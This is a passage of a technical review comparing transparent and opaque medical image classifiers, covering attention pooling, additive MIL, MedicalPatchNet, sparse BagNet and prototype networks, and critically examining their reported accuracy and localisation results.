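- A high weight means that later layers receive more of a patch, which does not make the patch a reason for the diagnosis. On a malignant slide, the network may give normal tissue a high weight for contrast. A patch with a low weight can still matter, because the later layers are nonlinear.
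- Attention weights have no sign. Some benign tissue looks like cancer, and a network may give it a high weight because it counts against the diagnosis.
- A patch has one weight, however many diagnoses the network distinguishes. If the choice is between benign, suspicious and malignant, the weight does not show which of the three the patch favours.
- Attention weights ignore how patches combine in the classifier. Two tumour patches with moderate weights may together settle a diagnosis that neither would settle alone.

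*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) likewise warns that patches with low attention can contribute substantially to the prediction. These objections are strongest when several nonlinear layers follow the pooling step, as in the networks that Javed and colleagues describe. With a single linear layer, patches do not interact in the classifier, and multiplying a patch's attention weight by its evidence shows whether the patch counts for or against a diagnosis. If the network has several outputs, the same multiplication gives the patch's contribution to each diagnosis separately.

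### Scoring each patch before adding

For networks with a nonlinear classifier, Javed and colleagues changed the order of two operations. Let ψ be the classifier, a small neural network. An ordinary attention model adds up the weighted patches and then classifies the sum. The additive model classifies each weighted patch and then adds up the results:

attention: logit = ψ(a₁h₁ + … + a_Kh_K)

additive: logit = ψ(a₁h₁) + … + ψ(a_Kh_K)

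Each term in the second line is one patch's contribution. With several diagnoses, ψ produces one number per diagnosis, so every patch has a signed contribution to each diagnosis.

The change prevents the network from learning some rules. Suppose ψ subtracts 1 from its input and replaces negative results with zero, and two patches each supply a weighted value of 0.8. The attention model adds them to get 1.6 and outputs 0.6. The additive model applies ψ to each patch before adding, so it gets zero for both and outputs zero. Another ψ might handle this slide, but no additive model can make the effect of one patch's embedding depend on another's once the weights are set. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that the design is less expressive, but report finding no practical case in which this mattered.

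They tested it on three public collections. Camelyon16 contains lymph nodes, some with breast cancer that has spread. The other two contain lung cancers, which the network sorts into two subtypes, and kidney cancers, which it sorts into three. They also made an additive version of TransMIL, a design that updates each patch embedding with information from all the others before pooling. The table shows each model's AUROC before and after it became additive.

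| Pooling | Camelyon16 | Lung | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.707 → 0.687 | 0.925 → 0.924 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| Attention | 0.750 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.941 | 0.978 → 0.983 |
| TransMIL | 0.775 → 0.844 | 0.932 → 0.934 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

On lung and kidney slides, no change exceeds 0.006 in either direction. Javed and colleagues say the change adds interpretability without any loss of predictive performance, though the mean-pooling model scored lower on all three collections after it. They report no error bars and set no non-inferiority margin. Any loss on the two subtyping tasks therefore appears small, but how large it could be remains uncertain.

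The gain of 0.096 on Camelyon16 looks large but is hard to interpret because the test set has only 129 slides. If about 40% of them contain cancer, as in the whole collection, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09 by a standard formula.

The baseline was also weak. The ordinary attention model classified 77% of the slides correctly, while calling every slide benign would be correct for about 60% of the whole collection. The way they built the bags may be partly responsible. They divided each slide into several bags, gave each bag the slide's label and pooled the bags' votes. Their counts imply about 48 patches per bag, though they tried sizes up to 1,600. Cancer often covers less than 1% of a Camelyon16 slide. At 1% coverage, a random bag of 48 patches has a 62% chance of containing no cancer, so many bags labeled "cancer" would show only healthy tissue.

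Javed and colleagues suggest that the additive constraint reduced overfitting. That would fit the theory that a smaller model family can lower estimation error, but they did not test this explanation. A gain over a weak baseline may also disappear when the baseline improves.

### Heatmaps from the additive model

Javed and colleagues also asked a pathologist to outline all the cancer in the Camelyon16 test slides. They made two heatmaps from one additive model, one using the attention weights and the other using the patch contributions, and measured how well each identified the cancerous patches by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted patches that contain cancer, recall is the share of cancerous patches that are highlighted, and the area summarises both over all thresholds. The area was 0.36 for the attention heatmap and 0.42 for the contribution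 heatmap.

Both maps come from the same model, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the result. However, the improvement in localisation is modest and was measured against one expert's outlines. The attention weights also came from a network trained with the additive classifier, so an ordinary attention model might not score 0.36.

Two errors show how signed contributions can help developers. In one, the model misclassified a papillary kidney cancer as the chromophobe type. The attention map highlighted a piece of adrenal gland. The additive map showed that this piece had counted towards "chromophobe", while the model had correctly identified papillary cancer elsewhere on the slide. In the other, the model classified a benign lymph node as malignant, and the additive map traced the error to germinal centres, clusters of dividing immune cells that are normal in lymph nodes. Javed and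 colleagues found the same mistake on several other slides.

Additive maps, like saliency maps, show where the evidence is but not what it is. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* argues that they therefore give end users limited insight.

### Whether the contributions are Shapley values

Javed and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the patch contributions match Shapley values "without any approximation". The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a slide, a patch's Shapley value is the average change in the logit when that patch is added, across every possible order of adding the patches one at a time, starting with none. Most models have too many combinations to compute this exactly. In the paper's formal theorem, the contributions are only proportional to Shapley values.

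The claim is true if each patch's attention weight doesn't depend on the other patches on the slide. Adding patch B then changes the logit by the same amount wherever B comes in the order, so the average over all orders is that amount.

However, softmax weights depend on the whole bag. Removing a patch increases the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. In the three-patch example, removing A raises the weight of B from 0.3 to 0.75 and that of C from 0.1 to 0.25. The logit becomes 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.75, whereas with fixed weights it would be 1.1. The table compares the two calculations, assuming that an empty slide has a logit of 0.

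| Patch | Shapley value, weights fixed | Shapley value, weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −1.956 |
| B | +0.9 | +1.704 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.752 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.500 |

The recomputed values are not even proportional to the contributions, and the most influential patch is now A instead of B. The equivalence therefore holds only when the weights are fixed. A contribution map correctly shows how the patches add up to this logit, but not what the logit would be if the pathologist had cut the tissue differently and patch A were missing. In the TransMIL version, the map is an even poorer guide to the effect of a missing patch, because its absence also changes the embeddings of the others.

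### Pooling with pretrained encoders

The experiments of 2018 and 2022 trained the encoder and the pooling step together on collections of 58 to about 1,000 images. Many developers now freeze a large pretrained encoder and train only the layers after it, so every pooling method receives the same embeddings.

Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, compared pooling methods on nine tasks from seven collections of brain scans. They searched the same range of training settings for each method and repeated every test on three to five splits of the data. The encoder was a vision transformer trained on everyday photographs. They tested both pooling embeddings before classifying and classifying each slice before pooling the predictions. The second approach resembles the additive design because each slice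 receives its own score.

| Task (number of scans) | Mean pooling | Attention, pool first | Attention, classify first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, CT (662) | 0.701 | 0.625 | 0.648 |
| Bleeding, CT (1,149) | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.839 |
| Alzheimer's disease, MRI (2,294) | 0.689 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Alzheimer's disease, MRI (1,620) | 0.801 | 0.783 | 0.807 |
| Silent stroke, MRI (800) | 0.610 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
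| White matter disease, MRI (800) | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.664 |

With attention, classifying before pooling gave a higher AUROC than pooling first on three tasks and a lower one on the other three. The standard deviations between splits run from 0.006 to 0.121, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Harvey and colleagues conclude that the two orders perform about equally well. This supports additive models less than it appears to, because the two orders are algebraically the same model if the classifier is a single weighted sum and the software pools logits. They differ only when something nonlinear, such as the conversion to a probability, comes between classifying and pooling.

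Plain averaging (mean pooling) did surprisingly well. On the largest collection, 21,744 CT scans with or without bleeding, mean pooling reached 0.920, attention 0.919 and TransMIL 0.925. Training took 21 minutes for mean pooling and more than nine hours for TransMIL. Mean pooling followed by one linear layer is also about as easy to trace as pooling can be, because every slice has the same weight and a visible score.

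White matter disease was one exception. On 10,000 MRI scans, its AUROC was 0.689 with mean pooling, 0.713 with attention and 0.724 with an opaque 3D network that processes the whole volume. Harvey and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes abnormalities confined to one region, whereas the signs of Alzheimer's disease spread across many slices. The results for silent strokes don't fit this explanation. These strokes are often smaller than a centimetre, yet on the same scans their AUROC was 0.647 with attention and 0.666 with mean pooling. Errors in the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports, may also have obscured differences between the methods.

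*Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026), a follow-up study, covered the chest and abdomen as well as the head. To estimate how much a better pooling step could improve results, the researchers used experts' labels for individual slices to pool only the relevant ones, as a perfect attention mechanism would, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

| AUROC for the whole scan | Head CT | Chest CT | Abdomen CT |
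|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.920 | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Attention | 0.919 | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| TransMIL | 0.925 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Pooling by expert labels | 0.927 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

For bleeding in the head, the estimated ceiling is only 0.007 above plain averaging. With this encoder and a linear classifier, changing the pooling step can barely improve performance, so transparent and opaque versions are almost certain to tie. There is more room for improvement on abdominal scans, though Harvey and colleagues suspect that their ceiling there is too high, because some scans do not cover all the organs, which could create a shortcut.

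### Attention maps on scans

The same two studies tested whether attention finds the slices that experts marked as abnormal. They compared it with a bell-shaped curve centred on the middle slice, whose weights depend only on the scan's length and not on the image. On head CT, the curve ranked abnormal slices above normal ones with an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.736 for attention and 0.792 for TransMIL. On chest CT, where the task was to find blood clots in the lungs, the curve scored 0.780 and attention 0.558, only slightly better than guessing. The curve does well because abnormalities tend to lie near the middle of a scan.

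Attention pooling can therefore match other methods at classifying scans even when its weights are highest on the wrong slices. Harvey and colleagues improved the weights without changing the rest of the network. During training, their method penalises the network when its attention weights depart from a bell curve with the same average position and spread. Unlike the fixed curve, this one can move to wherever the network finds evidence.

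With the penalty, attention's localisation score rose from 0.736 to 0.871 on the head, from 0.558 to 0.866 on the chest and from 0.526 to 0.663 on the abdomen. The AUROC for whole scans rose by 0.006 to 0.014 on all three, which is within the variation between splits. This is direct evidence that constraining one component can make a map more plausible to an expert without measurably reducing accuracy. As Harvey and colleagues point out, it does not show that the highlighted slices drive the prediction, which requires separate tests of faithfulness.

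### The arrangement of tissue

Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging*, point out that attention pooling computes each patch's embedding and raw score independently of the neighbouring patches. The additive model built on it has the same limitation. Pathologists, however, often judge how tissue fits together. The grade of a prostate cancer depends on how well its cells form glands, and one type of breast cancer grows in single-file strands. A patch may be too small to show such a pattern.

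Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, built two artificial tasks from images of handwritten digits to test content and arrangement separately. In the first, a bag was positive if it contained a 9, and attention pooling scored an AUROC of 0.998. In the second, all bags contained the same digits, and a bag was positive if five particular digits lay close together. Attention pooling scored 0.505, about chance, because it never receives the digits' positions. TransMIL, which is designed to relate patches to one another, scored 0.532.

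Li and Su then shuffled the patch positions in real slides without changing the patches. On breast cancer slides, the AUROC of several established models hardly changed, including models that their developers describe as context-aware. Li and Su's explanation is that the mix of tissue types predicts the label fairly well and is easy to learn, so training reduces most of the error before the network learns anything from the arrangement of the patches.

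Li and Su's own model, ResTopoMIL, avoids this by training in two stages. In the first, one part of the model learns to classify a slide from the proportions of different tissue types, and is then frozen. In the second, another part links each patch to its nearest neighbours on the slide and learns a correction to the first part's logit. A penalty pushes this second part to produce different outputs for real and shuffled positions. ResTopoMIL scored 0.987 on the artificial arrangement task, but only 0.684 when Li and Su trained both parts together.

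The benefit was much smaller on real slides. All the models in the table below used embeddings from UNI, a large encoder trained on pathology images. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Attention | TransMIL | ResTopoMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast lesion type (BRACS) | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.901 |
| Prostate cancer grade (PANDA) | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Lung cancer type | 0.957 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
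| Breast cancer type | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.984 |

Attention pooling trailed ResTopoMIL by 0.011 to 0.020, though Li and Su designed ResTopoMIL and their tuning may have favoured it. They did not test an additive model. An additive model with the same kind of patch-by-patch attention also could not account for how the patches are arranged, so these gaps roughly indicate how much accuracy a hospital might lose by choosing one over ResTopoMIL, the most accurate model in the comparison.

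A model can use the arrangement of tissue and still produce a sum over patches. The second stage of ResTopoMIL combines each patch with its neighbours, averages the results over the slide and applies one weighted sum. By the same algebra as before, its correction splits into one contribution per patch. But each contribution also depends on the patch's neighbours and their neighbours, so a bright spot on the map marks a small area of tissue rather than a single patch.

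## Matched comparisons of models that judge each image patch separately

The models in the pooling experiments had to cut pathology slides into patches because a whole slide is too large for a network to process at once. A chest X-ray or retinal photograph fits into a network whole, but cutting it up makes the model more transparent. If the encoder receives one patch at a time, each patch's score can depend only on what that patch contains. However, the encoder can no longer compare distant parts of the image, which may reduce accuracy. Two research groups in Germany have measured this effect by training a patch-based model and an ordinary one on the same images.

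### How MedicalPatchNet works

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, built a patch-based classifier for chest X-rays. The software shrinks each film to 512 × 512 pixels and cuts it into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, each 64 pixels wide. One encoder, a standard design called EfficientNetV2-S, processes every patch separately and outputs a logit for each finding. The model averages the 64 logits and then turns the average, Z, into a probability with the sigmoid function:

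Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) / 64

Averaging the logits before converting them to a probability lets a few patches with strong evidence for a finding outweigh many with weak evidence against it. Suppose four patches show fluid around the lung and have a logit of 40 each, while the other 60 have a logit of −1 each. The average is 100/64, or 1.56, which gives a probability of 0.83. If the model converted each logit to a probability first and then averaged, no patch could add more than 1/64 to the average, and the result would be 0.31.

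The map for clinicians shows the 64 logits in colour, with red for evidence in favour of a finding and blue for evidence against it. Every patch has the same fixed weight, so setting one logit to zero leaves the other 63 contributions unchanged. Softmax attention lacks this property because its weights depend on the whole bag. But like the additive maps for slides, the map for clinicians does not show what the encoder responded to inside a patch.

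### Accuracy on CheXpert

Wienholt and colleagues trained the model on 223,414 films from CheXpert, a public collection. For comparison, they trained the same encoder on whole films, with the same starting weights and training schedule. They tested both on 668 other CheXpert films, so the test was not an external validation. They report averages over the ten findings that radiologists had outlined on the test films, and over all fourteen CheXpert labels.

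| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten findings, patches | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.841 |
| Ten findings, whole film | 0.908 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| All fourteen labels, patches | 0.902 | 0.763 | 0.851 |
| All fourteen labels, whole film | 0.911 | 0.798 | 0.844 |

The abstract gives only the AUROCs for the ten findings, which are almost identical for the two models. The other four labels are pneumonia, fracture, "pleural other" and "no finding". For these four, the averages imply a mean AUROC of about 0.89 for the patch model and 0.92 for the comparison model, and mean sensitivities of about 0.61 and 0.71 respectively.

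The test is also weakest for those four labels. Figures in the supplement to the preprint *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) imply that the test set has only about fourteen films with pneumonia, eight with "pleural other" and six with a fracture. Each label counts equally in the average, so missing one more fracture lowers the fourteen-label sensitivity by 1.2 points. Missing three more would account for the whole gap of 3.5 points.

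Repeating the experiment with another encoder, ConvNeXt-Base, gave a smaller difference in AUROC. Both models scored 0.903 on the ten findings. On all fourteen labels, the patch model scored 0.898 and the whole-film model 0.899. The patch model's sensitivity was again lower, by 1.8 points on both averages. Wienholt and colleagues trained each model once and set no non-inferiority margin. Together, the two experiments suggest that dividing the film into patches reduces performance only slightly on most of these findings, but they can't rule out a loss of a few points on the rare ones.

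### Patch size and pneumonia

Wienholt and colleagues point out that pneumonia is the exception. Its AUROC was 0.815 with 64-pixel patches and 0.906 with 256-pixel patches, which divide the film into quarters. A loss of 0.091 on one of fourteen labels lowers the average by 0.0065, so pneumonia alone could explain most of the 0.009 gap to the whole-film model.

One explanation is that pneumonia is hard to tell from other causes of a white patch in the lung without knowing how the whitening is distributed. Another is chance, since with fourteen positive films, an AUROC of 0.815 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14 by a standard formula. A comparison of two models on the same films is more precise, however.

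For most other labels, patch size made little difference. The AUROC for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, stayed between 0.966 and 0.971, and the average over all labels ranged from 0.900 to 0.911. Larger patches gave a slightly higher average AUROC but a coarser map.

The patch design nearly matched the whole-image design on chest X-rays but fell further behind on everyday photographs. Wienholt and colleagues trained both designs to name the objects in PASCAL VOC, a collection of scenes that often contain several kinds of object. After 30 passes through the training data, the AUROC was 0.959 for patches and 0.974 for whole images. They call this gap slightly larger than the one on X-rays, but sensitivity differed much more, at 0.640 for patches and 0.814 for whole images.

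### Where MedicalPatchNet's maps point

Wienholt and colleagues measured localisation by hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding. They compared two versions of the patch map with Grad-CAM maps from the whole-film model. Grad-CAM is a post hoc method that weights an encoder's last layer of features by their influence on the output. The "scaled" version of the patch map multiplies every patch logit by the predicted probability of the finding.

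| Finding | Patch map, raw | Patch map, scaled | Grad-CAM | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Lung opacity | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.559 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Mean of all ten findings | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

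The raw map had a mean hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM. However, it scored lower than Grad-CAM on six of the ten findings, and large leads on pneumothorax, lung lesions and devices raised its mean. Only about ten test films show a pneumothorax, and the interval for that hit rate runs from 0.5 to 1. The scaled map was more consistent, with a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM on nine findings.

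Scaling alone cannot change which of the 64 logits is largest, because it multiplies them all by the same positive number. The two versions presumably differ because of a smoothing step, in which the software shifts the film by small amounts, makes a map each time and averages the maps. Each shifted copy has its own predicted probability, so scaling gives more weight to the copies with confident predictions. Because of the averaging, a smoothed map is not an exact breakdown of one prediction, as the plain grid of 64 logits is.

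A second measure was the overlap between the highlighted area and the outline, as a share of their combined area. The scaled map averaged higher than Grad-CAM across correct detections, false alarms and missed cases (0.069 against 0.052), but Grad-CAM scored higher on correct detections alone (0.227 against 0.168).

All the maps did much worse than the radiologist, but part of that gap comes from the test itself. For an enlarged heart, radiologists outline the whole organ, whereas a model may respond only to its edges. A map can also miss the disease because the model missed it. The models wrongly flagged one film for pneumothorax, and the patch map and the post hoc maps all highlighted a chest tube, the same shortcut that misled other classifiers. A map that marks the tube fails the localisation test but is still useful to a developer.

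### How the sparse BagNet works

The other group, in Tübingen, limits the encoder by altering its filters instead of cutting up the image. Their model builds on BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. BagNet is an altered version of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer encoder. ResNet-50 contains many 3 × 3 filters, each of which combines a position with its neighbours and so enlarges the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect one output number. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of them with 1 × 1 filters, which combine only the numbers at one position. In the largest version of BagNet, the receptive field is 33 × 33 pixels.

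On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, this BagNet's top five predictions included the right category for 87.6% of images, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, an older opaque network. Brendel and Bethge attribute the small gap to opaque networks also relying heavily on local evidence. They masked parts of an image one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the combined effect. In a BagNet, the two must be equal when the masks are well separated. In VGG-16, they were nearly equal when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, but the difference was larger in deeper, more accurate networks.

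Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet to find diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its earliest signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that fit easily into 33 pixels of a 512-pixel photograph. The receptive fields overlap, with a new one every 8 pixels, so the model scores about 60 × 60 positions. The scores for class c (retinopathy or none) form an evidence map A_c, and the logit is the average of its N cells:

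z_c = (1/N) Σ A_c(i, j)

Training minimises the usual classification error, the cross-entropy CE, plus a penalty on the size of every cell in the maps:

loss = CE + λ Σ |A_c(i, j)|

The second term is an L1 penalty, and λ controls its strength. The penalty makes the map sparse, meaning most cells are zero. Averaging gives every patch of a diseased image the same push towards "retinopathy", including patches of ordinary retina. Ordinary retina also appears in healthy images, which push its score the other way. Where the two pushes nearly cancel, the penalty holds the score at zero. Microaneurysms appear mostly in diseased images, so their scores stay nonzero. A higher λ gives a cleaner map and, beyond some point, a less accurate model. Djoumessi and colleagues chose a value by judgement, looking for sparseness with little loss of accuracy.

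### The sparse BagNet on eleven datasets

Djoumessi and colleagues trained the sparse BagNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 by the same procedure on retinal photographs from the Kaggle collection, which comes from a Californian screening programme. They then tested both on held-out Kaggle images and, without retraining, on ten other datasets, a broader external validation than most transparent models get. In their discussion, they describe the BagNet's performance as "comparable to the black-box baseline model" on all of these datasets. The table gives the AUROCs with 95% intervals and the difference between the models.

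| Dataset (country, images) | Sparse BagNet | ResNet-50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (USA, 6,956) | 0.904 (0.894–0.913) | 0.935 (0.927–0.943) | −0.031 |
| IDRiD (India, 512) | 0.879 (0.838–0.913) | 0.864 (0.822–0.902) | +0.015 |
| E-Ophtha (France, 434) | 0.944 (misprinted) | 0.972 (misprinted) | −0.028 |
| FGA-DR (UAE, 1,841) | 0.789 (0.752–0.823) | 0.816 (0.768–0.858) | −0.027 |
| DIARETDB1 (Finland, 89) | 0.931 (0.870–0.981) | 0.811 (0.715–0.900) | +0.120 |
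| DDR (China, 12,513) | 0.926 (0.922–0.931) | 0.963 (0.960–0.966) | −0.037 |
| DR2 (Brazil, 445) | 0.922 (0.889–0.951) | 0.866 (0.825–0.905) | +0.056 |
| APTOS (India, 3,662) | 0.995 (0.992–0.996) | 0.972 (0.965–0.978) | +0.023 |
| FCM-UNA (Paraguay, 757) | 0.936 (0.918–0.952) | 0.967 (0.954–0.979) | −0.031 |
| Messidor-1 (France, 1,200) | 0.943 (0.929–0.955) | 0.954 (0.942–0.965) | −0.011 |
| Messidor-2 (France, 1,744) | 0.876 (0.859–0.894) | 0.925 (0.912–0.938) | −0.049 |

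The BagNet scored lower than the opaque model on seven datasets and higher on four. The intervals do not overlap on Kaggle, DDR, FCM-UNA and Messidor-2, where the opaque model scored higher, or on APTOS, where the BagNet did. The published E-Ophtha intervals appear to be copied from the IDRiD rows, since they are the same to three decimals and neither contains the corresponding E-Ophtha score.

The mean of the eleven differences, which seems to support the word "comparable", is almost exactly zero only because of DIARETDB1. Without that dataset it is −0.012. DIARETDB1 has 84 diseased images and only five healthy ones, so each healthy image is in a fifth of the pairs that AUROC counts, and one healthy image that the ResNet ranked too high could produce the entire difference of 0.120. Weighting all eleven differences by number of images gives a mean of −0.024, though DDR supplies two-fifths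 of the images.

On Kaggle, the fall in AUROC from 0.935 to 0.904 raises the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order from 6.5% to 9.6%. On DDR that share doubles, from 3.7% to 7.4%. The claim that the models are "comparable" has more support on overall accuracy, which Djoumessi and colleagues had chosen as their main measure. The Kaggle accuracies are 0.906 and 0.914, with overlapping intervals, and the BagNet is ahead on five of the eleven datasets. But its accuracy was 6 points lower on DDR and 10 points lower on FCM-UNA, and on Kaggle it found 70.9% of the diseased eyes, while the ResNet found 76.5%. Because no margin was fixed in advance, "comparable" has no definite meaning here. The AUROCs show a real loss on several large datasets and a real gain on one.

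### Lesions in the BagNet's evidence map

The evidence map was much better than a post hoc map at finding lesions. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 Kaggle test images with mild or moderate disease. The software drew up to twelve 33 × 33-pixel boxes per image around the cells with the most evidence. A marked lesion appeared in 96.0% of these boxes according to the abstract, or 94.1% according to the results table, compared with 65.6% of boxes drawn from Guided Backpropagation, a post hoc method applied to the ResNet.

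In images with mild disease, 78.3% of the boxes contained a lesion that the ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 97.0% in images with moderate disease. Djoumessi and colleagues describe the differences between mild and moderate disease as minor, but mild disease is what the model is meant to catch. Images with mild disease also contain fewer lesions for the boxes to hit.

On five external datasets with marked lesions, between 65.6% and 96.5% of the BagNet's boxes contained a lesion, compared with 0% to 33.6% for Guided Backpropagation. The 0% was on DIARETDB1, where even boxes placed at random on 84 diseased retinas should sometimes contain a lesion, so that comparison may have had a technical fault. This would not change the conclusion, because the BagNet also led by a wide margin on the other four datasets.

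These figures measure how many boxes were right. Djoumessi and colleagues did not measure how many lesions the map missed, but they did examine false alarms. Two clinicians looked at 30 images that the BagNet had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as a single microaneurysm, that were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A clinician can check this kind of error quickly, and the group later tested the boxes in a reader study with six ophthalmologists.

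### Separating the costs of the map, the penalty and the small patches

The sparse BagNet differs from ResNet-50 in its evidence map, its L1 penalty and its small receptive field, and any of these could have lowered its AUROC. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) keeps the receptive field unchanged and adds an evidence map to ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks, first without the penalty and then with it.

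Adding the map to ResNet-50 doesn't change which functions the network can represent, because the ordinary network's logit already splits into one contribution per cell, as DenseNet-121's does. On Kaggle retinal images, the AUROC was 0.923 for the ordinary network and 0.926 for the version with a map. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, the figures were 0.988 and 0.983. These differences therefore give a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs.

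Adding the L1 penalty brought the AUROC to 0.923 on retinal images and 0.979 on chest images. VGG-16, which normally has several nonlinear layers after the encoder, scored 0.938 on retinal images both in its ordinary form and with the evidence map and penalty. An evidence map with a mild penalty seems to barely lower the AUROC when the receptive field is large.

This suggests that the small receptive field is the main cause of the BagNet's lower performance on Kaggle. However, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.935 in the earlier study and 0.923 here, on what appears to be the same filtered collection, so training choices alone can shift the AUROC by 0.012. The penalty may also reduce the AUROC more in a BagNet than in a ResNet. Separating the effects of the receptive field and the penalty would require training a BagNet with and without the penalty on all eleven datasets, which no published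 comparison in this series has done.

The large receptive field reduces transparency. In ResNet-50 it covers 427 × 427 pixels of a 512-pixel image, so a bright cell in the map may get its score from tissue far away. Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge that these maps are coarse. Both designs give each cell's exact contribution to the logit, but a cell's position closely limits where the evidence came from only in the BagNet.

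### What a sum of patch scores cannot represent

Some diagnostic rules are out of reach for any model that adds up independent patch scores, however good its encoder. Take two signs, A and B, that appear in distant patches. Let c be the total score of a scan with neither sign, and let A add α and B add β. The model calls a scan positive if its score is above a threshold t. There are four kinds of scan:

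| Signs present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | c |
| A only | c + α |
| B only | c + β |
| Both | c + α + β |

A model that judges each patch separately can still apply the rule "both signs present". With c = 0, α = β = 1 and t = 1.5, only scans with both signs score above the threshold.

No choice of scores can implement the rule "exactly one sign present". The rule requires c + α > t and c + β > t, which add to 2c + α + β > 2t. It also requires c ≤ t and c + α + β ≤ t, which add to 2c + α + β ≤ 2t, contradicting the first result.

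Even the rule "both signs present" fails if a sign can occur more than once. A scan with two instances of one sign and none of the other must stay at or below the threshold, so c + 2α ≤ t and c + 2β ≤ t. Averaging these gives c + α + β ≤ t, so a scan with one of each sign also stays at or below the threshold. Brendel and Bethge describe the same weakness using a picture of five unconnected wheels, which gives a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle does.

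Medicine has rules of both kinds. Enlarged lymph nodes beside one lung raise suspicion of cancer or infection, while enlargement on both sides is typical of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. A model that adds patch scores cannot single out the one-sided cases. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often shows as an enlarged heart together with cloudy areas in both lungs. Such a model can add up evidence for each of these signs, but extensive clouding in one lung and a normal heart could produce the same total.

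The limit applies only to signs too far apart to fit in one patch, and a model can often avoid it when a local cue can replace the distant comparison. Wienholt and colleagues report that their model matched the whole-film one on every finding except pneumonia. The matched findings include an enlarged heart, which seems to require comparing the heart's width with that of the chest. A patch that shows the edge of the heart where lung would normally be may be enough to detect it.

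Retinal disease offers a more direct test. In the first paper on the sparse BagNet, *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, Djoumessi and colleagues recommend the design for very small signs scattered over the image, but add that its explanations may be poor when lesions cover much of the retina, as in advanced disease. In a separate study, *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025) trained a BagNet without the L1 penalty and a ResNet on two grading tasks. One task used five grades of diabetic retinopathy, and the other used six grades of age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina with larger lesions.

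| Accuracy | Diabetic retinopathy | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.859 | 0.745 |
| ResNet | 0.857 | 0.782 |
| BagNet with attention between patches | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| ResNet with attention between patches | 0.854 | 0.786 |

The BagNet matched the comparison model on the disease with small lesions and scored 3.7 points lower on the one with larger lesions, as expected from the argument about local evidence. Adding attention layers, which let the patches exchange information, recovered 2.3 of those points. The extra layers also increased the network from 16 to 63 million parameters, so some of the gain may come from size. With attention, the score in each cell also depends on other patches, so the evidence map no longer shows what each small area contributes alone.

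## Matched comparisons of models that compare a scan with learned examples

Prototype networks mark a region of a new scan as evidence and display the training image it most resembles. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, for everyday photographs. Researchers have since adapted it to mammograms and chest X-rays, and Guo (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Medical Applications*, applied similar case-based reasoning to brain-wave recordings from intensive care.

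### From patch embeddings to a diagnosis

*This Looks Better than That* (2024) divides these networks into an encoder, a prototype layer and a prediction head. The encoder can be any opaque image network, including a large pretrained one that developers leave frozen, so only the prototype layer and prediction head are open to inspection.

The prototype layer stores a fixed number of prototypes, each a list of numbers as long as one patch embedding. For every patch, the network computes the squared distance d between the prototype p and the patch embedding h, and converts it into a similarity score s. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, use this formula in a model for breast masses:

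d = ‖p − h‖²

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when a patch matches the prototype exactly. The score falls toward zero as the match gets worse. ProtoPNet takes each prototype's highest score anywhere in the image, multiplies it by a weight for each class and adds up the results for each class.

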